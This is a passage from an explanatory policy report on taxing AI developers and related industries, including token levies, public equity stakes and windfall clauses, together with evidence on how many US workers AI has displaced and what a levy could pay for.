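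In their basic model, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption a year from now compared with consumption today. Economists think people discount the future by about 4 per cent a year, which would make β about 0.96 and the tax rate about 4 per cent. A 4 per cent tax would apply to all the AI's capital each year, so it would take far more than 4 per cent of the profit. If $100 worth of capital grew to $120 in a year, the government would take $4.80 and leave $115.20 to keep growing.

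In the basic model, the speed of AI's growth does not affect this rate. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the money less, and the two effects cancel out. Korinek and Lockwood consider a stronger second effect more realistic. With the same β and 20 per cent growth before tax, the best rate is then about 11 per cent. The 4 per cent figure is therefore only a rough guide, and it has no bearing on what OpenAI or Anthropic should pay today.

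In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, a comment on an earlier draft of their paper, the Harvard Business School economist Weinzierl (2025) sees less need for new kinds of tax. Most rich countries already tax consumption, dividends, capital gains and company profits. He thinks displaced workers would be a bigger problem. A basic income might not be enough for people who had lost their careers, so he suggests also subsidising work, including work that people find meaningful but that pays little today.

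Weinzierl adds that, efficiency aside, taxing capital may help people see the economic system as legitimate. The same reasoning could support a levy on AI developers, even a somewhat inefficient one, if the public resented their wealth. He is more sceptical about the second stage, questioning whether people could tax AI if it were beyond their control.

### Telling rent from reward for risk

The Tax Foundation disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood about token taxes, but both favour focusing taxes on economic rent, because investors would still fund a project if they did not receive the rent. In an AI economy, rent might come from land, radio spectrum, monopoly power or a dataset that no rival can copy. Korinek and Lockwood say that a government able to identify pure rent could tax it at close to 100 per cent.

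Risk makes rent hard to identify. Suppose ten investors each put $1 billion into a different AI company. Nine companies fail, and the tenth pays its investor $12 billion. That investor's $11 billion profit looks like rent, but the group has made only $2 billion on its $10 billion. Each investor accepted a likely loss only because there was a chance of a large win. If the government took half of the $11 billion profit and gave the other nine investors nothing for their losses, the group would get back only $6.5 billion. Investors who expected this would not fund any of the companies.

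A tax that treated gains and losses alike would avoid this. The government would still take $5.5 billion from the winner, but it would refund half of each loser's loss, or $4.5 billion in total. That would leave it with $1 billion, half of what the group earned. In theory, a cash-flow tax works this way. Companies deduct investments immediately but cannot deduct interest, and the government shares fully in their losses.

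The refunds would be politically difficult. If OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 counted in full, a 21 per cent tax would entitle it to a refund of about $2.3 billion for that quarter. Congress would also have to end the interest deduction. The Tax Policy Center warns that windfall profits are hard to tax under the current system and may not bring in much revenue for years. Taxing rent is a good long-term goal, but it would not pay for a retraining programme soon.

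### What counts as AI

General taxes also avoid the need to define AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce search engine results is AI-related, since those results can indirectly generate data for training AI models.

Tokens are not a standard unit, although they seem more precise. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) acknowledge this in *Position*, even though they support a token tax. Each model uses a program called a tokenizer to split text into tokens, and the same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. If one model split a letter into 800 tokens and another split it into 1,000, a fixed tax per token would make the total tax on the letter 25 per cent higher for the second model. Companies can also misreport how many tokens they used, because outsiders see only the output.

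Irwin and colleagues would tax a percentage of the customer's bill, so different token counts would matter less. Cloud companies would check the token counts that developers reported. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the developer's system.

Suppliers could reduce a tax on the bill by labelling AI as ordinary software. The insurer's supplier could sell a $600,000 package of claims software and say that only $100,000 of the price was for AI, so a 3 per cent tax would raise $3,000 instead of $18,000. Casar's minimum charge, based on the market value of tokens, would limit this, but officials would have to estimate that value.

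An automation tax would also have to distinguish machines that replace workers from machines that help them, a problem Lawrence Katz raised. Bret Bogenschneider, an accounting professor at Texas A&M University-Kingsville, said in Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that autonomous AI agents might be easier to define than robots that follow instructions.

Tax law already draws lines that look just as arbitrary. US rules treat off-the-shelf software differently from custom software. Britain charges VAT on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on cakes, so a tribunal had to decide in 1991 whether Jaffa Cakes were cakes, and it ruled that they were. Faivre and Cen argue that governments can tax something measurable without first settling what AI is. A levy could work despite some disputes over borderline cases, especially at a low rate, since companies have less reason to relabel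 their products to avoid 3 per cent than 30 per cent. But the easiest things to measure, such as electricity, often have the weakest connection to lost jobs.

### The same help for the same loss

A fund for people displaced by AI would treat workers with similar needs differently. Suppose an insurance claims handler loses a $60,000 job to AI, and a necktie maker loses a job with the same salary because fewer men wear ties. They have the same bills and may need the same training, but the fund would help only the claims handler. It would also exclude workers who lost their jobs to imports.

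Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, add that the cause of a layoff is hard to prove. Many of the companies that blamed AI for large layoffs were in financial trouble or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. A federal programme for workers displaced by trade has long reached few of the people it was meant for, partly because it is hard to prove that trade caused a layoff. Bunn and Muresiano would instead improve unemployment insurance for everyone.

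Supporters of special help for workers displaced by AI could reply that AI might eliminate similar jobs at many companies at once, so a claims handler dismissed by one insurer might find that no other insurer is hiring. But the government could offer longer support in any occupation that is losing jobs, whether because of AI, imports or changing fashions.

The equal-treatment objection is strongest against benefits reserved for workers displaced by AI. It does not rule out an AI tax that pays for help open to everyone, such as Kelly's higher unemployment benefits. But AI developers would then be paying to support the necktie maker, whose job loss they did not cause. Unless they owe the money for some other reason, such as their use of public data, the government might as well use general taxes.

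Improving unemployment insurance also involves a choice about who pays. Muresianu thinks charging higher insurance rates to employers with more layoffs discourages hiring, and wants to reduce or end the practice. Blanchard and Tirole's layoff tax would instead make employers pay more when they lay people off. If all employers paid the same rate, companies with few layoffs would cover more of the cost of layoffs at companies with many.

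### Finding the money

Some existing taxes already collect money from AI. Bunn and Muresiano note that property tax from data centres helped Loudoun County, Virginia, reduce the tax burden on residents in 2025. They also expect governments to collect capital gains tax when investors sell AI shares that have risen in value.

The Tax Policy Center would tax income from capital more heavily in every industry, partly because an AI tax cannot both slow automation sharply and raise a lot of money. In the budget study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, AI lowers federal debt most when workers lose their jobs to it and the gains go to people at the top, but debt still rises as a share of GDP. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary income tax rates, debt would fall below its current 101 per cent of GDP.

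Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that advanced AI and robotics undermine the usual objection to taxing capital, according to TaxProf Blog. That objection is that workers earn more when they have better machines. If machines can work without people, having more of them may not raise wages.

General taxes are politically hard to raise. Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg that Congress will not raise capital gains taxes, and a national consumption tax would be unpopular with voters. Jeremy Bearer-Friend thinks new taxes are necessary because the corporate income tax already fails to reach large multinational companies. Opponents of an AI tax also don't always set aside money for workers. Muresianu, for example, supports a VAT but would use it to reduce the deficit and replace part of the income tax.

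Relying on existing taxes could also delay revenue from AI gains. AI investors can hold their shares for decades without paying capital gains tax, and under current law their heirs owe none on any increase in value before the inheritance. The Tax Policy Center lists ending that rule among its options, but until Congress does so, investors and their heirs may never pay capital gains tax on some of the largest gains from AI.

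## The case for taking shares in AI companies

A government that owned shares in AI companies would own part of any rise in their value, without waiting for investors to sell their shares and pay capital gains tax. Supporters see public shareholding mainly as insurance, because the shares would be worth the most if AI replaced much of the workforce and made AI companies enormously profitable, and little if AI fell short of expectations. Casar's allies also make the insurance argument for his revenue tax.

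### What a share pays

Suppose a government can either charge a developer a tax of 5 per cent of its revenue every year or take 5 per cent of its shares once. The table shows one year in each of three possible futures, assuming that the company pays all its profit to shareholders and that investors value it at 20 times that profit. The figures do not include the tax's effect on profit.

| Outcome | Revenue | Profit | 5% revenue tax | 5% share of profit | Market value of the 5% share |
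|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company is failing | $10bn | −$5bn | $0.5bn | $0 | $0 |
| Company does moderately well | $40bn | $4bn | $2bn | $0.2bn | $4bn |
| Company becomes enormous | $1,000bn | $500bn | $50bn | $25bn | $500bn |

The tax raises more each year in every case, because profit is smaller than revenue. But it takes half the moderately successful company's profit and adds to the failing company's losses. To match the tax in the enormous case, the government would need a 10 per cent share, which would bring in only $0.4 billion from the moderately successful company. With a share, the government would therefore collect most of its money in the enormous case, which is the future people fear, and take little from a struggling company.

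The government can also sell a share or borrow against it. In the enormous case, it could raise $500 billion at once, as much as the tax would bring in over ten years. Investors may pay a high price for shares long before the companies' profits arrive.

The insurance fails if the gains from replacing workers go to anyone other than AI developers. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* notes that the gains might go to the developers' suppliers, to companies that use AI, or to consumers. Owning shares in many industries would reduce this risk, but no portfolio captures gains that reach consumers as lower prices.

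### A tax paid in stock

In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. A company with no profit and little cash could still pay by issuing shares, which large companies do routinely. The shares would also give the public votes in the companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz leave the rate to politicians but do not envisage a controlling stake. They want a one-time tax because even a low annual one could eventually give the government control. If the aim is influence, they favour a public fund over giving shares to individuals, who rarely take part in running companies.

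Senator Bernie Sanders adopted the idea in his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, but set the rate at 50 per cent. Under the bill text from his office, the tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics, so it would cover chip makers and cloud operators as well as AI developers. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so Google would have to split Gemini from its search engine.

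Companies would pay in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund. Someone who owned ten shares before would still own ten, but their stake in the company would fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

Seven commissioners, no more than four from one party, would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would elect as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when doing so conflicted with the company's financial interests.

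Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. That would cost about $350 billion a year. The bill only authorises Congress to spend the money, so Congress would have to approve the payments separately and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead.

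The bill does not make clear where the cash would come from. Companies that lose money rarely pay dividends, and payouts cannot force the fund to sell shares, though it might still choose to sell some. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, argue that such a large fund could sell shares regularly without losing influence. But if it covered the whole payout by selling 5 per cent of its shares each year, its stake would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent in ten years.

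### Smaller stakes and voluntary promises

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the policy paper containing the idea a starting point. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI proposes handing over up to 5% stake to US government*, the company later discussed donating up to 5 per cent of its shares to start the fund, without agreeing final terms.

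Such a gift would be small compared with Sanders's plan. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $50 billion. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of that each year would distribute $2.5 billion, or about $7 for each American. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also object that a private deal might give the public no votes, that a later administration could undo it, and that the company might get weaker regulation in return.

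Altman proposed a much larger plan in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. According to minami's *Summary*, his American Equity Fund would each year collect 2.5 per cent of companies' market value in shares and 2.5 per cent of the value of land in dollars, then distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. Scrapbox's *Moore's Law for Everything* adds that only companies above a certain size would pay, and gives Altman's estimates of $50 trillion for US companies and $30 trillion for privately owned land. If nearly all that company value were taxable, the fund would receive about $2 trillion a year, or almost $8,000 for each adult.

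Because Altman's fund would include large companies in every industry, it would still collect if the profits from AI went to banks or retailers instead of developers. With an annual tax of 2.5 per cent, a company's original owners would have less than half of it after 28 years, about the share Sanders's tax would leave them immediately.

A company can also promise to share profits that it may never earn. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profit. The rate would rise with profit as a share of world output:

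| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest, a total of about $488 billion. Today, with world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profit would owe only $800 million. The clause would do almost nothing for workers who lost their jobs before AI profits became enormous.

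A Windfall Clause is a company's promise to donate part of any extremely large profits it makes from AI. It needs no legislation, and the money could go to displaced workers in any country. Signing costs a company little while profits that large seem unlikely, which is also why O'Keefe and colleagues think US company law would let directors agree to it. They accept that taxation may be better overall, and they worry that companies could use contractual loopholes or accounting to escape their promise.

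### Ownership when machines do nearly all the work

The case for public ownership is strongest if people can no longer earn a living from work. In their September 2026 survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues expect that most income would then go to the owners of chips and robots. Once AI can supply all the essential instructions that machines need, instructions become abundant while hardware remains scarce. The shares of income going to AI software and to workers then both shrink towards zero.

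A token tax would therefore become less useful over time, because it taxes the software. A public fund that held only AI developers' shares might have the same problem, unless the developers also owned data centres or robots. Sanders's bill avoids this by covering the companies that make and run the hardware.

The survey favours universal basic capital, which gives everyone a claim on part of the income from capital. People could not sell or accumulate these claims, so that ownership would not become concentrated again. The payments would grow with the economy's capital, whereas a government would have to keep raising a basic income to match that growth.

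A tax on capital could produce the same incomes as public ownership of shares. Suppose one person in a town of ten owns all the machines, which earn $1 million a year. If the town takes half that income in tax or owns half the machines, it has $500,000 to share, or $50,000 each. Growiec and colleagues predict that private owners would have more reason to hide or move their capital under the tax, and would also lobby to stop the basic income from growing as fast as their profits. The researchers call this prediction speculative.

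The survey compares the direction of each policy's effects but does not estimate their size, so it cannot show that a 50 per cent stake is better than a 5 per cent one. It also assumes that people remain in control of AI. Its argument for buying or taking shares before full automation comes from Korinek and Lockwood, who see broad ownership as a way to avoid very high capital taxes later.

### Whether a share tax is a taking

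The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair value when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. AI companies' shareholders would probably argue that a compulsory transfer of shares is a taking. Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares dilutes the existing ones without confiscating them. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax that businesses paid in oyster shells.

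The outcome may depend on whether judges think shares are interchangeable enough to be treated like cash. Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that no court has settled this for publicly traded stock, and the comparison is weaker for a company whose shares aren't publicly traded. They also cite the legal scholar Ari Glogower, who writes that courts are more likely to find a taking when the government collects property for a particular purpose. Earmarking the shares for displaced workers could therefore make the tax harder to defend.

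### Prices and new investment

Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) warns that nobody can know what a donation of OpenAI shares is worth until they trade publicly. This matters less for a tax paid in shares, since the government can collect half the shares without knowing their price. But the payout in Sanders's bill depends on the shares' value, which would be based on market prices where they exist and on recent sales or appraisals elsewhere. If share prices fell by half, so would the maximum payout. Alaska's oil fund, a model for the bill, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 the next year.

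Dilution is a more serious problem because Sanders's one-time tax would in effect recur. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after paying the initial tax, so the fund and the private owners each hold $500 billion. It sells $100 billion of new shares to build data centres, which turn out to be worth what they cost. The company is now worth $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, or $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion, so the earlier owners' stake falls from $500 billion to $450 billion.

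Those owners have lost $50 billion on an investment that broke even. They would avoid a loss only if the $100 billion project added at least $200 billion to the company's value. The company could borrow instead, but lenders may not want to finance a developer that is losing billions each quarter. The fund could also prevent this loss by paying for its half of the new shares, but that would put public money at risk.

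Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that even their smaller tax would reduce investment in AI, but they consider the harm AI is already doing more serious. Windfall Trust adds that investors might leave because a government that had taken shares once could do so again.

### A shareholder that also regulates

The government buys from AI companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, argues that the government could not remain neutral if it also owned part of them. Windfall Trust expects that owning shares would give the government a reason to protect AI companies' profits and favour established firms over new competitors.

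Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that the fund will have less to distribute if public directors vote for workers and the environment at the expense of profit. Both problems could occur, because members of the public would want higher dividends as shareholders but might want slower automation as workers. A small stake without votes would reduce this conflict but give up the influence that Sanders, Bearer-Friend and Polcz want.

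### The same payment for everyone

A universal dividend does little for someone who has just lost a job. By Sanders's estimate, a claims handler who lost a $60,000-a-year job would receive about $1,000, the same as a colleague who kept working and a shareholder who got rich from AI. The handler would need help with rent and retraining, perhaps years before the fund paid its first dividend.

Instead of paying everyone, Congress could direct the money to displaced workers, since the bill also allows spending on living standards. The $350 billion that would pay each American about $1,000 could replace a full $60,000 salary for 5.8 million people.

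## How many workers AI has displaced and what the tax could pay for

No count of the workers AI has displaced comes close to 5.8 million. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that US employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Payroll records and government surveys give different results, partly because they measure different things.

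### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The 142,393 figure comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce. AI accounted for 21 per cent of the cuts announced in 2026. In November the share was 28 per cent, or about 21,000 jobs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

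Total announced job cuts fell by 41 per cent over the same period, from 1,170,821 in the first 11 months of 2025 to 692,510 in the first 11 months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Cuts that employers attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while all other cuts fell by about 566,000. AI may be displacing more people, or employers may be citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Challenger records the reason an employer gives, so its count cannot distinguish between these explanations.

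Challenger's count leaves out most layoffs. US employers laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in a typical month of 2025, more than twice as many as Challenger counted in 11 months of 2026. Some of the announced cuts, however, have not happened yet. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

### Young people whom firms do not hire

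The strongest evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, then compares how employment in each group has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

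Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. In June 2026, young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4 per cent.

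This gap arose because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the occupations most exposed to AI as in those least exposed. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite other research with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed college graduates in California.

The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI instead of using it as an aid, as one would expect if AI were responsible. But the economists don't claim to have proved a cause. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Something else may have hurt graduate jobs, or AI may be hurting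 them because they depend on knowledge that people learn from books. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

The total number of missing jobs is modest. The two most exposed groups employed about 57 per cent of workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 21 jobs per 100, the missing jobs would equal at most about 1.2 per cent of employment in the sample. Few of the people who would have held them count as displaced workers.

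### Surveys that find little change

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, examined whether AI had changed the mix of occupations across the whole labour market. Its researchers explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk, but they found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that later Yale research still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

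Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. This looks like a weaker labour market for everyone rather than a wave of AI layoffs.

These results are compatible with the payroll study. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that the government survey behind much of this research has a far smaller sample than ADP's records, so it provides little information about exposed workers in a narrow age group. A national survey could also miss every layoff in Challenger's AI count, because even if all 142,393 people were still looking for work, they would raise the unemployment rate by less than 0.1 percentage points in a labour force of about 170 million. The surveys are good evidence against mass displacement up to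 the first half of 2026, but weak evidence against the displacement of about a hundred thousand people.

### Why one lost job is hard to pin on AI

Suppose the insurer loses half its customers in the same year that AI halves the number of claims handlers it needs for each claim, so it goes from 40 handlers to 10. If we count the effect of AI first, AI eliminated 20 jobs and the loss of customers eliminated 10, but those numbers are reversed if we count the loss of customers first. Both counts are valid, and nobody could tell from the insurer's records which of the 30 people lost their jobs to AI. If some handlers retired and the insurer didn't replace them, those jobs would have disappeared without layoffs.

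Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in job cuts. A struggling company may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising, which Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* calls "AI washing". Other companies keep quiet because replacing people with software can damage their reputation, as Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* explains. Amazon cut more than 30,000 jobs in a few months from October 2025, during a push into AI, but said it was reducing bureaucracy.

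Federal and state laws, known as WARN acts, require larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it has to name the technology. By May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices, and none had cited AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

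AI may still have displaced workers in New York. The state changed the form without changing the law behind it, so employers may doubt that they have to answer. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether it has to be the only cause. But none of those companies cited AI on the state's form, even though employers across the country readily cite it in the job-cut announcements that Challenger counts.

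A California law that takes effect in July 2027 will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, and the state will publish quarterly totals. The law leaves existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Connecticut's version took effect in October 2026. New York's AI Labor Information Act would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce. Its supporters were asking the governor to sign it in August 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

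The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill in Congress, would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department to publish the results (Office of Sen. Warner, 2025). They would report the people they laid off, hired or retrained substantially because of AI, and the vacancies they left unfilled for the same reason (Workplace Privacy Report, 2025). The vacancy data would capture some of the hiring slowdown that layoff notices miss, but not the jobs that a growing firm never creates. A separate bipartisan bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal tracking of AI layoffs and forecasts for individual occupations, according to Osmonbekov. Both bills would give researchers better data, but employers would still judge for themselves whether AI was the cause.

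### What could trigger a payment

Employers' answers about whether AI caused job cuts would become less reliable if money depended on them. An insurer would tick the box for AI, whatever the real cause, if doing so got its claims handlers better benefits at no cost to the company, but it would blame falling sales if ticking the box cost it money. One New York bill would give employers this second incentive, because they would owe affected workers a 90-day transition with continued work, equivalent pay or retraining when AI was a substantial cause of large job cuts. Wilful violations could cost up to $10,000 a day.

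Officials could investigate each layoff instead, as they did for workers displaced by trade, but they would face the same problem as the insurer with 10 handlers left. A trigger based on national statistics avoids these disputes. Casar's tax rates, for example, rise with unemployment. The official unemployment rate was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, and the broader measure in Casar's bill usually runs only a few tenths of a point higher, so his tax would still be at its lowest rate even though the job cuts blamed on AI have more than doubled. Unemployment also rises for many other reasons. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions natural disasters and economic disruptions.

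Congress could also offer extra help to anyone laid off from a shrinking occupation. That would be easy to check, but it would help few people today because total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has grown. The simplest rule is to help everyone who is laid off, whatever the cause. That rule would cover about 20 million US layoffs a year (1.7 million a month), more than a hundred times the number that employers blame on AI.

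### Whether automation shrinks tax revenue

Bill Gates and others argue that the government needs a new tax because machines don't pay income tax. Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, tested whether revenue really falls, using data from 19 European countries between 1995 and 2016. They divided tax revenue into three parts:

revenue = (tax rate on labour × wages) + (tax rate on capital × income from capital) + (tax rate on goods × sales)

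Automation can reduce the first part without changing the total if profits or sales grow enough. The economists estimated how each part changed as industrial robots and information technology spread.

| Period | Industrial robots | Information technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2007 | Total revenue fell; taxes shifted from capital to goods | No effect on total revenue; taxes shifted from capital to labour |
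| 2008–2016 | No effect found | No effect found |

In the early period, robots reduced income from both labour and capital. Information technology also reduced employment, but it raised wages enough for total labour income to grow. AI software is more like information technology than industrial robots, so the study gives some reason to doubt that AI will drain public budgets. It is not strong reassurance for the United States, though, because taxes on labour made up only about 32 per cent of revenue in these countries in 2016, compared with about three-quarters of federal revenue in the US. The later period also coincided with the financial crisis, although the economists checked whether that explained their results.

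In the model that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles used to calculate the best robot tax, government revenue rises as machines get cheaper. Cheaper machines raise output, and robot makers earn no profit, so the gains go to non-routine workers as higher pay. A progressive income tax takes a larger share of those high salaries than it took of routine workers' pay. The government would collect much less if the gains instead became profits, or increases in share prices that investors never cash in.

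Whether the government loses money on the insurer's 20 displaced claims handlers depends on how many find work. Their $1.2 million in wages brought in about $304,000 a year, from payroll taxes of 15.3 per cent and income tax of about 10 per cent. The insurer's extra profit brings in about $145,000 in corporate tax. The government therefore breaks even once roughly half of the handlers have new jobs at their old pay, without counting any tax from the AI developer and its suppliers. If the handlers stayed out of work for years, the government would lose money every year and probably pay them benefits as well.

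### What a levy would buy

The revenue of the two largest specialist AI developers gives a rough idea of what a levy could raise. Anthropic reported a run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's run rate is less certain. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts it at about $70 billion, but the $10 billion OpenAI took in from July to September would be only $40 billion over a year. The two companies' combined annualized revenue is therefore between $121 billion and $151 billion.

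The table uses $150 billion. That figure leaves out Google, Meta and other developers, but includes sales in other countries that a US tax might not reach. The table also assumes that customers buy as much AI as before and that the government spends nothing on administration.

| Levy on revenue | Raised per year | For each of 100,000 people | For each of 1 million | For each of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
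| 1% | $1.5bn | $15,000 | $1,500 | $150 |
| 3% | $4.5bn | $45,000 | $4,500 | $450 |
| 10% | $15bn | $150,000 | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| 30% | $45bn | $450,000 | $45,000 | $4,500 |

Replacing 75 per cent of a $60,000 salary for a year costs $45,000. Supporting 100,000 people at that level would cost $4.5 billion, which a 3 per cent levy would just cover. Supporting a million would cost $45 billion and need a 30 per cent levy. Supporting ten million would cost $450 billion, three times the companies' revenue.

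A levy of about the size Casar proposes could therefore support the workers whom employers currently report displacing, but it would leave little for retraining or creating jobs. Six months of support at the same level costs $22,500 per person, so helping all 142,393 people in Challenger's count would cost $3.2 billion, or 2.1 per cent of $150 billion.

The number of people who need help at the same time matters far more than the other assumptions. Raising the levy from 1 per cent to 10 per cent multiplies the money by ten. Cutting support from $45,000 to $10,000 a year, perhaps by offering only a training grant, lets the same money support four and a half times as many people. But the number of people in the table varies by a factor of 100, and nobody can forecast it well. It depends on how long people stay out of work as well as how many lose their jobs. If a million people were displaced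 every year, the fund would be supporting 500,000 at a time if each needed six months of support, and 3 million if each needed three years.

A levy on AI sales would raise more if sales kept growing quickly. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. If sales grew tenfold, from $150 billion to $1.5 trillion, a 3 per cent levy could support a million people at $45,000 each. Supporting 10 million would require sales of $15 trillion, about half the size of the US economy.

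A levy would fall short even if AI sales and layoffs grew together, as its supporters expect. A 3 per cent levy on the insurer's subscription raises only $900 a year for each displaced handler, however many insurers automate. At that rate, it would take 25 years to recover the cost of six months' support. The levy looks adequate today only because most AI revenue seems to come from customers who have not replaced anyone. AI companies take in more than $1 million for every job cut that employers blame on AI. If customers increasingly bought AI to replace staff, that ratio would fall, and a fixed percentage would cover less and less of the cost of supporting displaced workers.

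### A charge per token or a share of the price

Whether the tax is a fixed charge per token or a percentage of the price also matters when AI gets cheaper quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens and its price falls at that pace. A 3 per cent tax and a fixed charge of 30 cents per million tokens would be the same amount at the start.

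| | Price per million tokens | 3% tax | Fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10.00 | 30 cents | 30 cents | 3% |
| After one year | $0.77 | 2.3 cents | 30 cents | 39% |
| After two years | $0.06 | 0.2 cents | 30 cents | 507% |

Within two years the fixed charge would be five times the price of the AI, which would discourage many uses, including ones that don't replace workers. The percentage tax, by contrast, would raise only about $1,400 from the insurer after one year, while a fixed charge would still raise $18,000 if the insurer used the same number of tokens.

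Actual prices per token won't fall this neatly. Epoch AI measured the cost of a given level of performance, and some of the savings come from models that need fewer tokens for the same task. Many customers also switch to better, more expensive models instead of keeping the savings. That helps explain why AI companies' revenue has multiplied even as AI has become cheaper, and the money raised by a percentage tax would have grown with it. Congress could adjust a fixed charge every year, but prices can change severalfold between one budget and the next.

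### The coal tax that fell behind

The United States already taxes an industry to pay for harm to its workers. Since 1978 a tax on coal has funded the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which supports miners disabled by inhaling coal dust when no mining company can be made to pay. Since 1986 the usual rate has been $1.10 a ton for coal from underground mines and 55 cents a ton for coal from surface mines, capped at 4.4 per cent of the price.

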